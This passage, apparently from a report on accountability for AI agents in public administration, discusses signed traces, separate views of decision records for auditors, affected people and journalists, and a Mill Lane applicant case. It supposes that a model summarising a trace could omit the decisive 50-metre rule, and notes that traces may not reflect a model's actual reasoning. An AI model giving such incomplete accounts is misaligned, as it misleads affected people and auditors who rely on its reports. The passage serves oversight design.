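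These checks can show that the model wrote the words in a trace and that nobody changed them, but not that the trace accurately reflects the model's reasoning. The second log is also another store of personal data. Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields an auditor needs, with its own limits on access and retention.

### Different views for different readers

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each group a different view of the same record. Auditors need to know which permissions and policies applied and where the information came from. A person affected by a decision may need to know only what action concerned them, under what authority it was taken, which organisation was responsible and how to get it corrected. Every view would carry the same identifier, so people could trace a later explanation back to the original event.

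Few published systems seem to offer a process for challenging an agent's action and getting a remedy. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring or traces, but only one clearly described such a process. The sample wasn't representative, and the systems may have had procedures that the documents didn't mention.

For Mill Lane, the man's view could contain his application, the map result, the version of the notes the agent read, and the parts of the trace about his case. The auditor would see everything, including other applicants' cases. The journalist would first get the letters, anonymised figures on refusals, and the auditor's findings. When the seal ended, the journalist would also get redacted traces.

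Whoever prepares the narrower views could still hide the most important line. If the city asks a model to summarise the trace for the applicant, the summary may again omit the 50-metre rule. Each view should therefore quote the original passages and mark every deletion. An auditor could compare a random sample of these views with the full files, which would take far less time than reading the whole archive.
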